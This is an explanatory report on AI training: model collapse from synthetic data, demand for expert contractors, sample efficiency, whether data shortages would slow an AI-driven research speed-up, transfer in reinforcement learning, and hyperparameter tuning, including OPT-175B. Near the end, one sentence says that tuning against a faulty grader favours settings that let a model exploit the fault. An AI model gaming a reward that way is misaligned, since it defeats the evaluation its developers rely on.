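If all the data is kept, the square of the error never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which adds up to π²/6, or about 1.64, the number in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports experiments in which collapse no longer occurred when artificial data was added to the real data instead of replacing it. Developers can keep their old data, so these results largely answer the fear that collapse is unavoidable.

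*Position* (2025) points out that the proportion of real data can even shrink towards zero. In the height example, it is only 1 per cent by the hundredth generation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a theoretical thesis, also finds that keeping as little as 1 per cent of real data makes a qualitative difference.

However, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse generally persists when real and artificial data are mixed, unless the artificial share becomes vanishingly small. The conflict comes partly from different meanings of "collapse". The height example shows only that the error stays within a limit, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data. If 10 per cent of the heights come from a source that is consistently 5 cm too high, the average will be 0.5 cm too high however many heights the researchers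 collect. Keeping old data stops random errors from building up but does not remove a consistent bias. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulating data protects only models that meet certain mathematical conditions, and that others can collapse even if the original data is kept.

These calculations mostly assume that nobody filters the artificial data. DeepSeek kept only solutions that passed a check, and Meta used verifiers to filter masks. Filtering adds information the generating model did not have, provided the checker is more accurate than the model. However, a filter can only choose among the examples it receives. If a model no longer produces pictures of a rare disease, somebody has to find real ones and have a doctor label them.

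## Will models keep needing so much human expertise?

Verifiers and tasks that models set themselves reduce the human work needed for each example, but models still need far more examples than people do. How much expertise developers will have to buy depends on sample efficiency (how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill) and on how well training for one task carries over to others. Two essays from 2026 reach different conclusions. One emphasises how little today's models learn from each example, while the other predicts that AI systems will find better ways of learning.

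### Progress through more data

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI has improved mainly because developers added more and better data. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example. Reinforcement learning fits this account because it produces successful attempts for the model to train on. It works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so developers also need demonstrations from experts in every field. He thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

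One of Patel's reasons is that freely available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can collect a public model's answers and train on them, but cannot see the hyperparameters or training tricks behind it. If the tricks mattered most, he argues, catching up would take longer. This is fairly weak evidence, because staff move between companies and developers such as DeepSeek publish their methods.

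Patel's comparison with people is stronger. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Patel rejects the common reply that evolution did the pre-training for us, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and a leading model's weights take up terabytes, so evolution could not have stored the equivalent of trained weights. Evolution might have found a better way of learning, but then developers still need to find one too. Evolution also doesn't explain why a pre-trained model needs so many experts for each new skill, when an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers.

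Reports from contractors partly support the figure of hundreds of experts. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes a school social worker in Florida who trains models through Mercor. She estimates that her project employs hundreds of people, including 40 on her team. They write tasks based on fictional cases, such as compiling a pupil's history from interviews, school records and a medical report, and other teams review the model's answers. But social work includes many skills, so the project may not employ hundreds of people for each one.

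Each expert may also contribute only briefly. Mercor's job listing for a *Bilingual Speech-Language Pathologist* offers $80 to $120 an hour for about 20 hours a week over four to six weeks. A hundred people on those terms would work 8,000 to 12,000 hours and earn between $640,000 and $1.44m. That would be far too much teaching for one student, but a developer can afford it because its model will use the skill millions of times. Patel agrees that developers can automate common office tasks even though models learn inefficiently. He thinks the harder jobs to automate are those that regularly raise problems unlike anything in the training data.

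### How much data could a larger model save?

Larger models learn more from each example. Patel puts the human brain at about 100 trillion connections and leading models at about 5 trillion weights, so a model 20 times larger might seem likely to learn as efficiently as a person. He rejects this idea using a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 along with their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

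L is the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting the next word. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and data. The term A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited data. The researchers estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28.

The computing power for training is roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, a developer gets the lowest loss when 1 per cent more weights would help exactly as much as 1 per cent more data. That happens when:

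α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α, or 0.82, times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all. The data term could therefore grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. Because the data term changes slowly with D, this allows a large cut in data:

reduction in data = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

So an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data for the same loss, which Patel rounds to ten. A model 20 times larger would need 4.5 times less, and one 100 times larger would need 6 times less. The result doesn't depend much on β. If α is 0.34, the reduction stays below a factor of 19 for any value of β. Dividing even the lowest estimate of the gap with people, 50,000, by 8.5 would leave a gap of nearly 6,000.

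By this calculation, enlarging today's models cannot close the gap on its own. But the formula describes one way of training, and researchers may find a better one. It also measures word prediction, so a developer cannot use it to work out how many lawyers it would need to teach a model contract review.

### Learning more from the same text

Training methods have some room to improve. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computing power for pre-training grows fourfold. The Stanford team therefore looked for the best way to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate for a childhood.

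Showing the model the same text many times helped at first, but the model eventually memorised it and did worse on new text. Enlarging the model caused the same problem. The team reduced it by using weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, at up to about 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million weights each did better together than the team estimated a single infinitely large model would.

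Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination, even with unlimited computing power. In further training on mathematical text, their models did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion. These fairly simple changes probably save so much data because developers had little reason to economise on text while it was plentiful. But even if the 5.17-fold saving could be multiplied by the 8.5-fold saving from the Chinchilla formula, which neither result establishes, the total would be only 44-fold.

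Past progress in training methods is harder to interpret. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models. They attribute most of the rest to methods that help more as computing power increases. Both figures measure savings in computing power, which a method can achieve without reducing the amount of data needed. Better data may also explain much of the measured progress, as Patel would expect.

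### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

The more optimistic essay is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

- **Quantity:** the developer needs more data of a kind it already has, such as further programming tasks of the same difficulty.
- **Quality:** the developer has examples of a skill but needs better ones, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems.
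- **Coverage:** the data leaves out a skill altogether. A developer may have thousands of finished financial models, for example, but no record of how an analyst builds one.

Forethought grants much of the sceptics' case about the near future, and thinks data shortages could significantly delay when AI systems take over AI research. Code is plentiful, but there are few records of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run. If reinforcement learning carries over poorly from one task to another, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job.

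After that point, Forethought expects AI systems to improve their own software faster and faster without needing many more chips. More experiments would take more computing power, but they could all use the same data. These systems could then look for a learning method as efficient as a person's. Forethought thinks such a method would also work well on tasks other than those used to develop it. A network trained to play chess plays Go badly, but DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning procedure.

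Patel's calculation doesn't contradict this, because it covers only larger versions of current models. He leaves open whether AI systems that learn inefficiently could do the research needed to fix that. A reader commenting on the newsletter version of Forethought's essay argues that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, where each new idea comes with few examples. AI systems may therefore need to learn about as efficiently as people before they can speed up research much.

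Forethought expects people to keep doing the parts of AI research for which little data exists, while AI systems do the rest. Without people, AI systems would have to make up for their weak judgement with constant checks and tests. This would be slow, but Forethought thinks the systems' speed and numbers could compensate. The disagreement is largely about how much of AI research depends on judgement that experts cannot easily turn into training data.

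### Beyond what experts can demonstrate

Even a successful AI researcher would eventually run out of human work to copy. Forethought uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the best data a developer can easily obtain from experts or from things people have made. Examples close to the ceiling include a recording of an expert demonstrating how to design an experiment, and an environment in which a model has to rebuild complex existing software. So far, developers have improved their data mostly by removing bad examples and hiring better experts, but neither method can take the data far above the level of the best people.

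To go further, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any they were trained on, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. R1-Zero is some evidence for this in mathematics, since it learned from checked answers without demonstrations.

Setting hard problems may not stay easy, however. Dagens PS describes a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI. He writes problems that he is sure no model will solve for two years, and the latest version of ChatGPT solves them within half an hour. He can still check the answers, but in law or research strategy, checking an answer may take as much expertise as doing the task. Forethought's argument is therefore weaker for those fields than for mathematics.

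New techniques also arrive without a body of human writing about them. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people wrote. If an AI system invented a replacement, the next model would have only a few papers to learn from. Forethought says that AI systems might then become worse than people at AI research again, at least for a while. The systems could write their own tutorials and practice problems for the new technique, but this would take time and computing power. Models also often learn less from AI-written text than from human text.

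### What if the handicap grows?

Forethought argues that these problems would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements in AI would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each taking two-thirds as long as the one before. If a lack of human data makes each improvement take 50 per cent longer, the three take 18, 12 and 8 months. The total rises from about 25 months to 38, but each improvement still takes two-thirds as long as the one before.

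The argument requires the handicap to stay roughly the same from one step to the next:

| Handicap | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Steps take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Steps take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long | 18 months | 24 months | 32 months |

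If the handicap grows by less than half at each step, the acceleration only weakens. If it grows by half, the acceleration disappears, and if it grows by more than half, progress slows down.

Forethought expects the handicap to stay constant because no step above the ceiling, not even the first, can draw on human examples. But the first new techniques will probably resemble the Transformer, which people have written a great deal about, and later ones may resemble it less. Results may also become harder to check as they go further beyond what people understand.

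The handicap could also shrink. Once AI systems learn as efficiently as people, a few papers about a new technique might be enough for them to learn it. They could read everything written about it and practise in thousands of copies at once, while people would have had little time to gain experience with it. Data may also get gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. Recent progress would then already include some of the slowdown, and passing the ceiling might even speed things up. Forethought thinks a sudden slowdown at the ceiling is more likely, but would be surprised if it more than doubled the total time. This is a judgement, as the essay doesn't estimate the size of the handicap from data.

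### Records of other people's work

An AI system that was very good at AI research would still have to learn other jobs. Forethought calculates that if the system learned as efficiently as a person, recordings of 1,000 people at work for four months would give it about 300 years of experience in their job. Learning from recordings would remove most of the work that experts now do for developers, because nobody would have to write tasks or scoring guides.

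Companies might refuse to hand over such recordings, because a model trained on them could help their competitors. A developer could offer to use the data only in a model for that company, or pay more than the data is worth to its owner. But refusal can be profitable even when everyone would gain from a deal. Forethought imagines three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and each make $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry's annual profit would rise from $3 to $9. If only two sold, it would rise to $5, but the third company could take $4 of that because it would have the only scarce ingredient. Each company would therefore rather be the last to sell, since an equal share of the $9 is only $3. Forethought isn't sure how realistic the example is, and expects competition to force most companies to adopt AI eventually.

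### Does training on one task help with others?

Until models learn more efficiently, how much expertise developers need depends heavily on how well reinforcement learning carries over to new tasks. The results so far are mixed. After training in Surge AI's simulated customer-support company, GLM 4.6 improved by 4.5 to 7.4 per cent on three outside tests, according to *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*. One tested customer service for a shop and the other two tested the use of software tools, so all three had much in common with the training.

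Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tested transfer between tasks with less in common. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on one text-based environment at a time: household chores, online shopping or a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. They then tested it on all three. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model completed:

| Trained on | Household chores | Online shopping | Box puzzle |
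|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 |
| Household chores | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Online shopping | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 |
| Box puzzle | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 |

Training greatly improved the model at the task it was trained on, but often made it worse at the others. The starting model had learned to shop in a short earlier round of training, so the lower scores in the shopping column show how easily it lost a recently learned skill. A small model trained on one environment is also an extreme case, since leading developers train much larger models on many environments together.

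Demonstrations before reinforcement learning helped the model keep a skill, but only if they covered that skill. In a second experiment, the team first trained the model on demonstrations of chores, shopping and laboratory work. Practice on the box puzzle then reduced its shopping score by only 11 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in the first experiment. But the demonstrations did not include the box puzzle, and practice at shopping reduced the puzzle score by 36 per cent, compared with almost nothing in the first experiment. Developers may therefore need some data for every skill they want a model to keep. This data need not come from experts, since the model itself produced the demonstrations of chores and shopping.

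Some cheaper changes also helped. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions of the household tasks in about half of the attempts. After this training, the model scored 23.8 per cent on shopping, compared with 15.2 per cent without the added details, though this was still below its score before training. Training on the abstract box puzzle preserved other skills better than training on the more realistic household chores, apparently because the puzzle required longer plans and gave the model more information to process. The team tested only four environments, including one set in a laboratory, and calls this evidence indicative. If the finding holds for larger models, developers could rely less on expensive copies of real offices.

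### Demand within and across skills

Demand for experts in one skill seems to fall once a model has learned it. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that projects in a speciality shrink as the model improves, and that a speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor found the model needed fewer of her corrections within a few weeks. But projects can shrink for other reasons. VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* describes Mercor contractors who analysed videos and expected to work until December, but had their hours cut when the project paused. The article gives no sign that the model had finished learning.

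Demand across all skills has kept growing. When Fortune reported on Mercor in January 2026, the company claimed on its website to pay about $2m a day at an average of $86 an hour, which implies about 23,000 hours of work a day. Since September it has claimed to pay more than $4m a day at $91 to $111 an hour, which implies at least 36,000 to 44,000 hours. By the company's own figures, hours grew by more than half in about eight months, although some of the work may have come from its rivals.

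The work spans many fields. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* lists astronomers, comedians, industrial engineers and poets among the experts Mercor wanted. Some of the new work also requires more senior people, as the sceptics predicted. Al Bayan reports that Surge AI offered investment bankers $300 to $500 an hour and partners at venture capital firms up to $1,000.

Foody expects most jobs in ten years to consist largely of training AI agents, though Mercor would profit if he is right. Arno Solin, a professor of machine learning at Aalto University in Finland, would not recommend a career in data labelling, according to Dagens PS.

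Developers have yet to cover a lot of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 public tests of AI agents with a list of 18,797 tasks that American workers do. The tests cover only 924 of the tasks, about 5 per cent. Mercor has a commercial interest in finding a large gap. The map also leaves out developers' private training data and any tests that models have already mastered, so a task missing from it may be one that models already do well.

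How much expertise the remaining tasks would take depends mostly on how well training on one task carries over to others. If each of the 18,797 tasks needed 300 experts for 100 hours each, at $100 an hour, one task would cost $3m and the whole list about $56bn. At $4bn a year, roughly the combined sales of Mercor and Handshake, the work would take about 14 years. If training carried over enough that only one task in ten needed its own experts, it would take less than a year and a half.

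## Why does training need repeated tuning, and how much can search algorithms do?

Even with good data, a developer's first attempt to train a model rarely works well, so the training needs tuning. Search programs, which optimists expect to take over this work, can do much of it when a training run takes minutes or hours. When a run takes months, engineers can make only a few attempts, so they search for good settings on small models and apply the results to the large one.

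### Why nobody tries every combination

The public log *DCLM Replication* records five rounds of tuning. A team trained a model with 7 billion weights, using settings from the published DCLM model. The error kept jumping, so the team lowered the learning rate for the second run. For the third, it also shuffled the data more thoroughly and lowered a setting called beta2 to match the published value. The fourth run returned beta2 to its old value, and the fifth kept the lower beta2 but restored the original learning rate. The team concluded that beta2 was important and that the higher learning rate "might not matter?", so its first guess, that the learning rate was causing the jumps, was probably wrong.

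Beta2 is a setting in Adam, the most popular procedure for adjusting weights. Adam keeps a running average of how large the calculated corrections have been, and takes smaller steps when they have been large. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − beta2) steps, which is 1,000 steps if beta2 is 0.999 and 20 steps if it is 0.95. A lower beta2 therefore makes Adam react sooner when the corrections suddenly grow.

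Engineers have to guess at causes because they cannot try every combination of settings. Eight settings with five possible values each give 5^8 = 390,625 combinations. At an hour per run, one machine would need about 45 years to try them all. For a large model that Meta trained in 2021, a single uninterrupted run would have cost about $2m, so trying all the combinations would have cost over $770bn.

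Testing one setting at a time would take only 33 runs, but settings interact. Suppose four runs give these error rates:

| | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 10% | 11% |
| High learning rate | 12% | 9% |

Suppose an engineer starts with small batches and a low learning rate, and the best result requires raising both. If raising either one alone makes the model worse, she will miss that result by testing one change at a time. Real training behaves similarly. A correction based on more examples is less noisy, so the model can take a larger step in that direction. A common rule is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so the rate doubles when batches become four times as large.

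*Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives this rule mathematically. It also finds that when engineers tune learning rate, batch size and momentum together, many combinations come close to the best result. (Momentum controls how much of the earlier corrections carries over into the next one.) A search therefore has to change several settings at once, but it doesn't have to find the single best combination.

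### Five engineers and a thousand chips

The best public record of tuning at scale is the 114-page logbook of OPT-175B, a large model that Meta trained in 2021. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain in *OPT* that they wanted to match GPT-3 and let outside researchers study the result. Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 chips for three months, according to *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), unofficial notes on a workshop where Susan Zhang spoke. The training needed about 33 days of continuous computing, which left two months for design and tuning.

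The first month produced about ten false starts. The engineers began with settings from another project at their lab, tried less weight decay, moved towards GPT-3's published settings and changed the limit on the size of each correction, often reverting to an earlier configuration. They then found a bug in the code that split the model's calculations across chips. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that quotes the logbook, says the bug had made some of the early tuning runs worthless. The eleventh configuration was the first full-scale attempt, but the error curves showed serious problems, so the engineers switched to a twelfth.

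During the main run, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, the engineers paused training, ran diagnostic tests, removed the faulty machines and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that software restarted the run automatically at least 70 more times.

The other problem was divergence, when the model's error suddenly rises and does not come back down. The engineers noticed that it tended to come with two warning signs: a spike in the values in the network's last layer and a collapse in a scaling factor. The program multiplied the error by this factor because the 16-bit numbers used in training cannot hold very small values, which would otherwise become zero. The engineers learned to go back to a saved copy from before the collapse, lower the learning rate and continue training.

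Zhang and colleagues tried other fixes during the run. Tightening the limit on each correction from 1.0 to 0.3 helped early on. Replacing Adam with a simpler procedure stopped progress, so they changed back. Resetting the scaling factor helped some runs recover but not others. They could not test each change properly because that would have meant repeating large parts of the run with and without it. According to Teague, the team had no formal process for experiments and settled most questions by debate.

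The OPT-175B training run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. The chips did useful work for an estimated 52 to 59 per cent of that time, according to *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website. Leaving the machines idle cost $2,500 an hour, according to the logbook, so a fault that went unnoticed for eight hours at night would have wasted $20,000. At that rate, the chips cost about $5.4m over three months, and their usefulness depended on a total of 15 months of engineers' labour.

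An experienced team might have had less trouble. Meta's engineers, for example, overlooked a different 16-bit number format with a much wider range of values. Developers have also automated some of this work since 2022. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week while training a model with 65 billion weights on 480 chips. The developers kept spare machines ready and saved 360 copies of the model so that each restart lost little work. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, about 99 per cent of which were handled by software.

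Engineers also have standard remedies for divergence. Google's PaLM team found that jumps in the error came from particular batches of data, so it restarted training from shortly before each jump and skipped a few batches. Google's *How can optimization failures be debugged and mitigated?* suggests testing a model for about 500 steps at twice its best learning rate and measuring the error at every step, which can reveal early instability that occasional checks miss. Engineers can treat early instability by starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually, and later instability by limiting the size of each correction. Software can apply these remedies automatically, but someone first has to work out what causes a new kind of failure.

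### Tuning can look like invention

Poor tuning can also mislead researchers about which designs are better. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs for predicting the next word: the LSTM, which dates from 1997; the recurrent highway network, a newer design by people; and NAS (neural architecture search), a newer design produced by a search program. Researchers had reported better results for both newer designs than for the LSTM.

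Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same automatic tuning. The table shows the perplexity of models with 24 to 28 million weights on two collections of text. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier published result | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
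| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM moved from last place to first. Training the same model twice from different random starting weights changed the perplexity by about 0.4. Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 reliable, so the LSTM's lead on both collections is probably real. On a third collection, where the models predicted single characters, the LSTM and the highway network performed almost equally well.

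The most likely explanation is that the inventors of the newer designs had tuned them more carefully than anyone had tuned the LSTM. Researchers almost inevitably spend more time on their own design than on the one they compare it with. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM, but *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached a similar conclusion with different methods. Better designs do exist, since the Transformer later replaced the LSTM in nearly all language models. But researchers can recognise one only if they tune the old design equally well, which adds work to every comparison.

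Good settings also depend on the data. An LSTM tuned on Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2, compared with 65.9 for one tuned on Wikitext-2. That difference is larger than the gaps between the three designs on the same data.

### Random trials

The simplest search program picks settings at random from ranges that an engineer has chosen. If each trial has a 5 per cent chance of landing among the best 5 per cent of settings, the chance that at least one of 60 trials does so is:

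1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent

The result is the same whether there are two settings or twenty, so 60 random runs are quite likely to include one of the best 19,531 (5%) of the 390,625 combinations.

*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that random trials are also more efficient than a regular grid, mainly because most hyperparameters make little difference to any one task. If only the learning rate matters, a grid of eight learning rates and eight batch sizes takes 64 runs to test eight learning rates, while 64 random runs test 64.

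But a setting in the best 5 per cent may not be good enough. If only one setting in 1,000 gives the result an engineer wants, she needs about 3,000 random trials for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. No number of trials will find the best learning rate if it lies outside the range she chose to search.

### Learning from earlier trials

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next trial. The program fits a statistical model that predicts the score of each untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. It then often picks the setting with the highest expected improvement:

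expected improvement = average of max(0, new score − best score so far)

Suppose the best score so far is 80. The program predicts that setting A would almost certainly score 81, while setting B is equally likely to score 74 or 84. A's expected improvement is about 1 point. B's is 2 points, because it has a half chance of gaining 4 and a bad result doesn't lower the best score. The program therefore tries B, even though B's average predicted score is only 79.

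Melis and colleagues used a program of this kind to tune six settings of one LSTM, which took about 1,500 trials. They found that most combinations close to the best one also gave good results, with each setting allowed to vary over roughly a fifth of its range. A grid of five values per setting could take 5^6 = 15,625 trials to reach that region. Random search would take about 47,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of a good result, if good results lay only there. A program that learns from its trials can therefore save a lot of computing when many settings matter at once.

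*Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra et al., 2011) found random search unreliable for one difficult kind of network, on which programs that learned from earlier trials did significantly better. According to its abstract, people had usually done the tuning because they can be very efficient when there is time for only a few trials. An engineer's judgement and computing power are therefore partly substitutes. A program can make up for a lack of judgement by running more trials, but only if each trial takes little time and computing power.

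This may explain the results of a poll at the 2022 workshop. According to Teague, participants most often tuned by hand, followed by grid, random and Bayesian search. Panel speakers were surprised that so few engineers used Bayesian search. One reason they gave was that engineers get only one real attempt at training the largest models, much like a rocket launch.

### Stopping weak runs early

A search program can also save computing by giving up on poor settings before training ends. In one common method, successive halving, the program starts many short runs and repeatedly continues only the best. (In the version below, it actually keeps a third of them each time.) *Infrastructure and platforms for training* gives an example, where an epoch is one pass through the training data:

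| Runs still going | Trained until epoch | Additional epochs of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 27 | 3 | 54 |
| 9 | 9 | 54 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 |

The whole search takes 243 epochs of computing. Training all 81 runs for 27 epochs would take 2,187, or nine times as much.

The method works only if early results predict later ones. Some settings make a model learn slowly at first but do well in the end, and the program will discard them. Early scores can also be noisy. An engineer who knows how a certain kind of model usually behaves can allow more time before the first cut, though this reduces the savings.

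### Searching for whole designs

Neural architecture search applies automated search to the design of the network as well as its settings. Zoph and Le (2016) had a program propose designs for the repeated unit in a language model. They had to train and test a network for each design, and they used reinforcement learning to adjust the program towards designs that scored well. The design that Melis and colleagues retested was the best of thousands of candidates.

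Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computing even when each is small. Training 1,000 candidates the size of OPT-175B at $2m each would cost $2bn. Researchers therefore had to search on small models and hope that the winning design would also work for larger models or other data.

Melis and colleagues found that the searched design came within 1.4 points of the LSTM on Penn Treebank, the text the program had used to choose it, but fell 3.9 points behind on Wikitext-2. They suggest that the design may have fitted Penn Treebank too closely.

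A good score also does not show that the search method was effective. People choose the parts that the program can combine, and if most combinations work fairly well, random choices may do nearly as well. Bergstra and Bengio had proposed random search as the natural baseline for methods that learn from earlier trials, and architecture search needs the same comparison. Melis and colleagues showed that a well-tuned human design could beat the best of thousands of machine-generated designs, but they did not compare architecture search with random search.

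### Copying settings from a small model

All these methods need many trials, so engineers have long tuned small models and guessed, often wrongly, what would suit a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that when a simple network was widened from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold. The small network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest one.

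A toy network shows the cause. It multiplies an input of 1 by n numbers U₁ to Uₙ, each typically about 1 in size, multiplies the results by another n numbers, V₁ to Vₙ, and adds everything up. One training step adds a small multiple of U to V. If θ is that multiple, which grows with the learning rate, the output changes by about:

θ × (U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²) ≈ θ × n

The change is 256θ in a network of width 256 and 8,192θ, or 32 times as much, in one of width 8,192. A learning rate that suits the narrow network therefore overshoots in the wide one. Dividing the rate by 32 everywhere would prevent this, but the numbers that represent each word at a language model's input don't grow more sensitive with width, so they would hardly learn at the lower rate.

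Yang and colleagues' solution, called maximal update parametrisation, sets the learning rate and the size of the starting weights separately for each layer. With Adam, doubling the width halves the learning rate of the middle and output layers but leaves the input layer's unchanged. Every layer then changes by a similar amount per step at any width, and the best overall learning rate stays about the same, so an engineer can tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one.

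The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. Yang and colleagues reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million weights. They ran a random search for training settings on this small model, then trained the large one once with the settings they found. The search took 7 per cent as much computing as pre-training the large model.

The model with the copied settings did better overall than the published GPT-3 of the same size, and about as well as one with 13 billion weights. Its scores on two tests of language prediction varied:

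| Test | 6.7 billion, copied settings | 6.7 billion, published | 13 billion, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, no examples given | 72.0 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| LAMBADA, no examples given | 73.5 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA, several examples given | 74.7 | 79.1 | 81.3 |

The comparison was not entirely fair. The new model represented the positions of words in a different way, and the team's own rerun of GPT-3 mistakenly kept the old one. The new model also kept diverging, so the team trained it with more precise 32-bit numbers. Some of the improvement may have come from these changes.

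A cleaner test used BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights. Settings copied from a model of about 13 million weights worked better than the published ones, while copying settings in the ordinary way made training diverge. The search tried 256 combinations and used about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

Not every setting carries over. Weight decay and other settings that stop a model from memorising its data depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, so Yang and colleagues did not expect them to carry over. The best size for the starting weights didn't carry over well to networks with more layers, and settings may not carry over to different data. Even so, the method supports the optimists' claim about tuning, because it lets a developer run hundreds of cheap trials for a model that it can afford to train only once.

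### Predicting settings with a formula

Developers can also use small training runs to choose settings for a larger one. They train small models with many combinations of learning rate and batch size, find the best combination for each model and dataset size, and fit a curve to the results. They then use the curve to calculate the settings for the larger run.

*Predictable Scale* (2025) describes 120 language models trained from scratch with different combinations of settings. The best batch size depended mainly on the amount of training data, while the best learning rate depended on both the amount of data and the number of weights. The paper proposes a formula for these settings that is a power law, the same kind of curve that relates error to the number of labels. It calls the formula "universal" and claims it holds across different data mixtures and model shapes.

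In a later report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a team used models with about 5 and 10 billion weights to predict the settings for one with 80 billion. The predictions depended strongly on the text used to measure the error and on the type of formula. The team found an explicit formula for the learning rate in only one other public report. That formula gave a lower value, even after a rough adjustment for the two models' different training schedules, so teams with similar methods can still arrive at different settings.

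Fitting a formula also takes a lot of compute. The "small" models in the AliceAI experiments trained on 100 to 600 billion tokens each, while the planned schedule for OPT-175B covered 300 billion. A large developer can justify this compute by using the formula for many later models, but a small one may have to use a formula fitted to someone else's data, which may not suit its own models.

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives another reason for repeated tuning. If developers compare designs or datasets at several sizes but tune some sizes badly, they may mistake a poor learning rate for a weakness of the design. Melis and colleagues found the same problem in 2017, but each mistake now costs much more.

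### What people still have to decide

A search program improves whatever score its engineers give it, so they have to choose one that reflects what they want. The AliceAI team found that the best learning rate depended on which text it used to calculate the score. A developer that wants a model to be good at both law and programming has to decide how much each should count. In post-training, the score may come from a faulty grader, and the search will then favour settings that help the model exploit the fault.

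Engineers also choose the mixture of training data. Zhang and colleagues left parts of a large text collection out of OPT-175B's training because those parts seemed to make smaller models unstable. In principle, a search program could treat the amount of each source as one more setting. But 20 sources with five possible amounts each give about 95 trillion combinations, and changing the data may also change the best learning rate, so someone has to choose a few mixtures worth trying.

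The same is true of the search space, the list of settings and ranges that the program may try. A space that is too narrow leaves out the best settings, and one that is too wide wastes most of the trials. The panel at the 2022 workshop saw the lack of agreed search spaces as one obstacle to using Bayesian methods. Melis and colleagues searched only six or seven settings, and this could still take thousands of trials.

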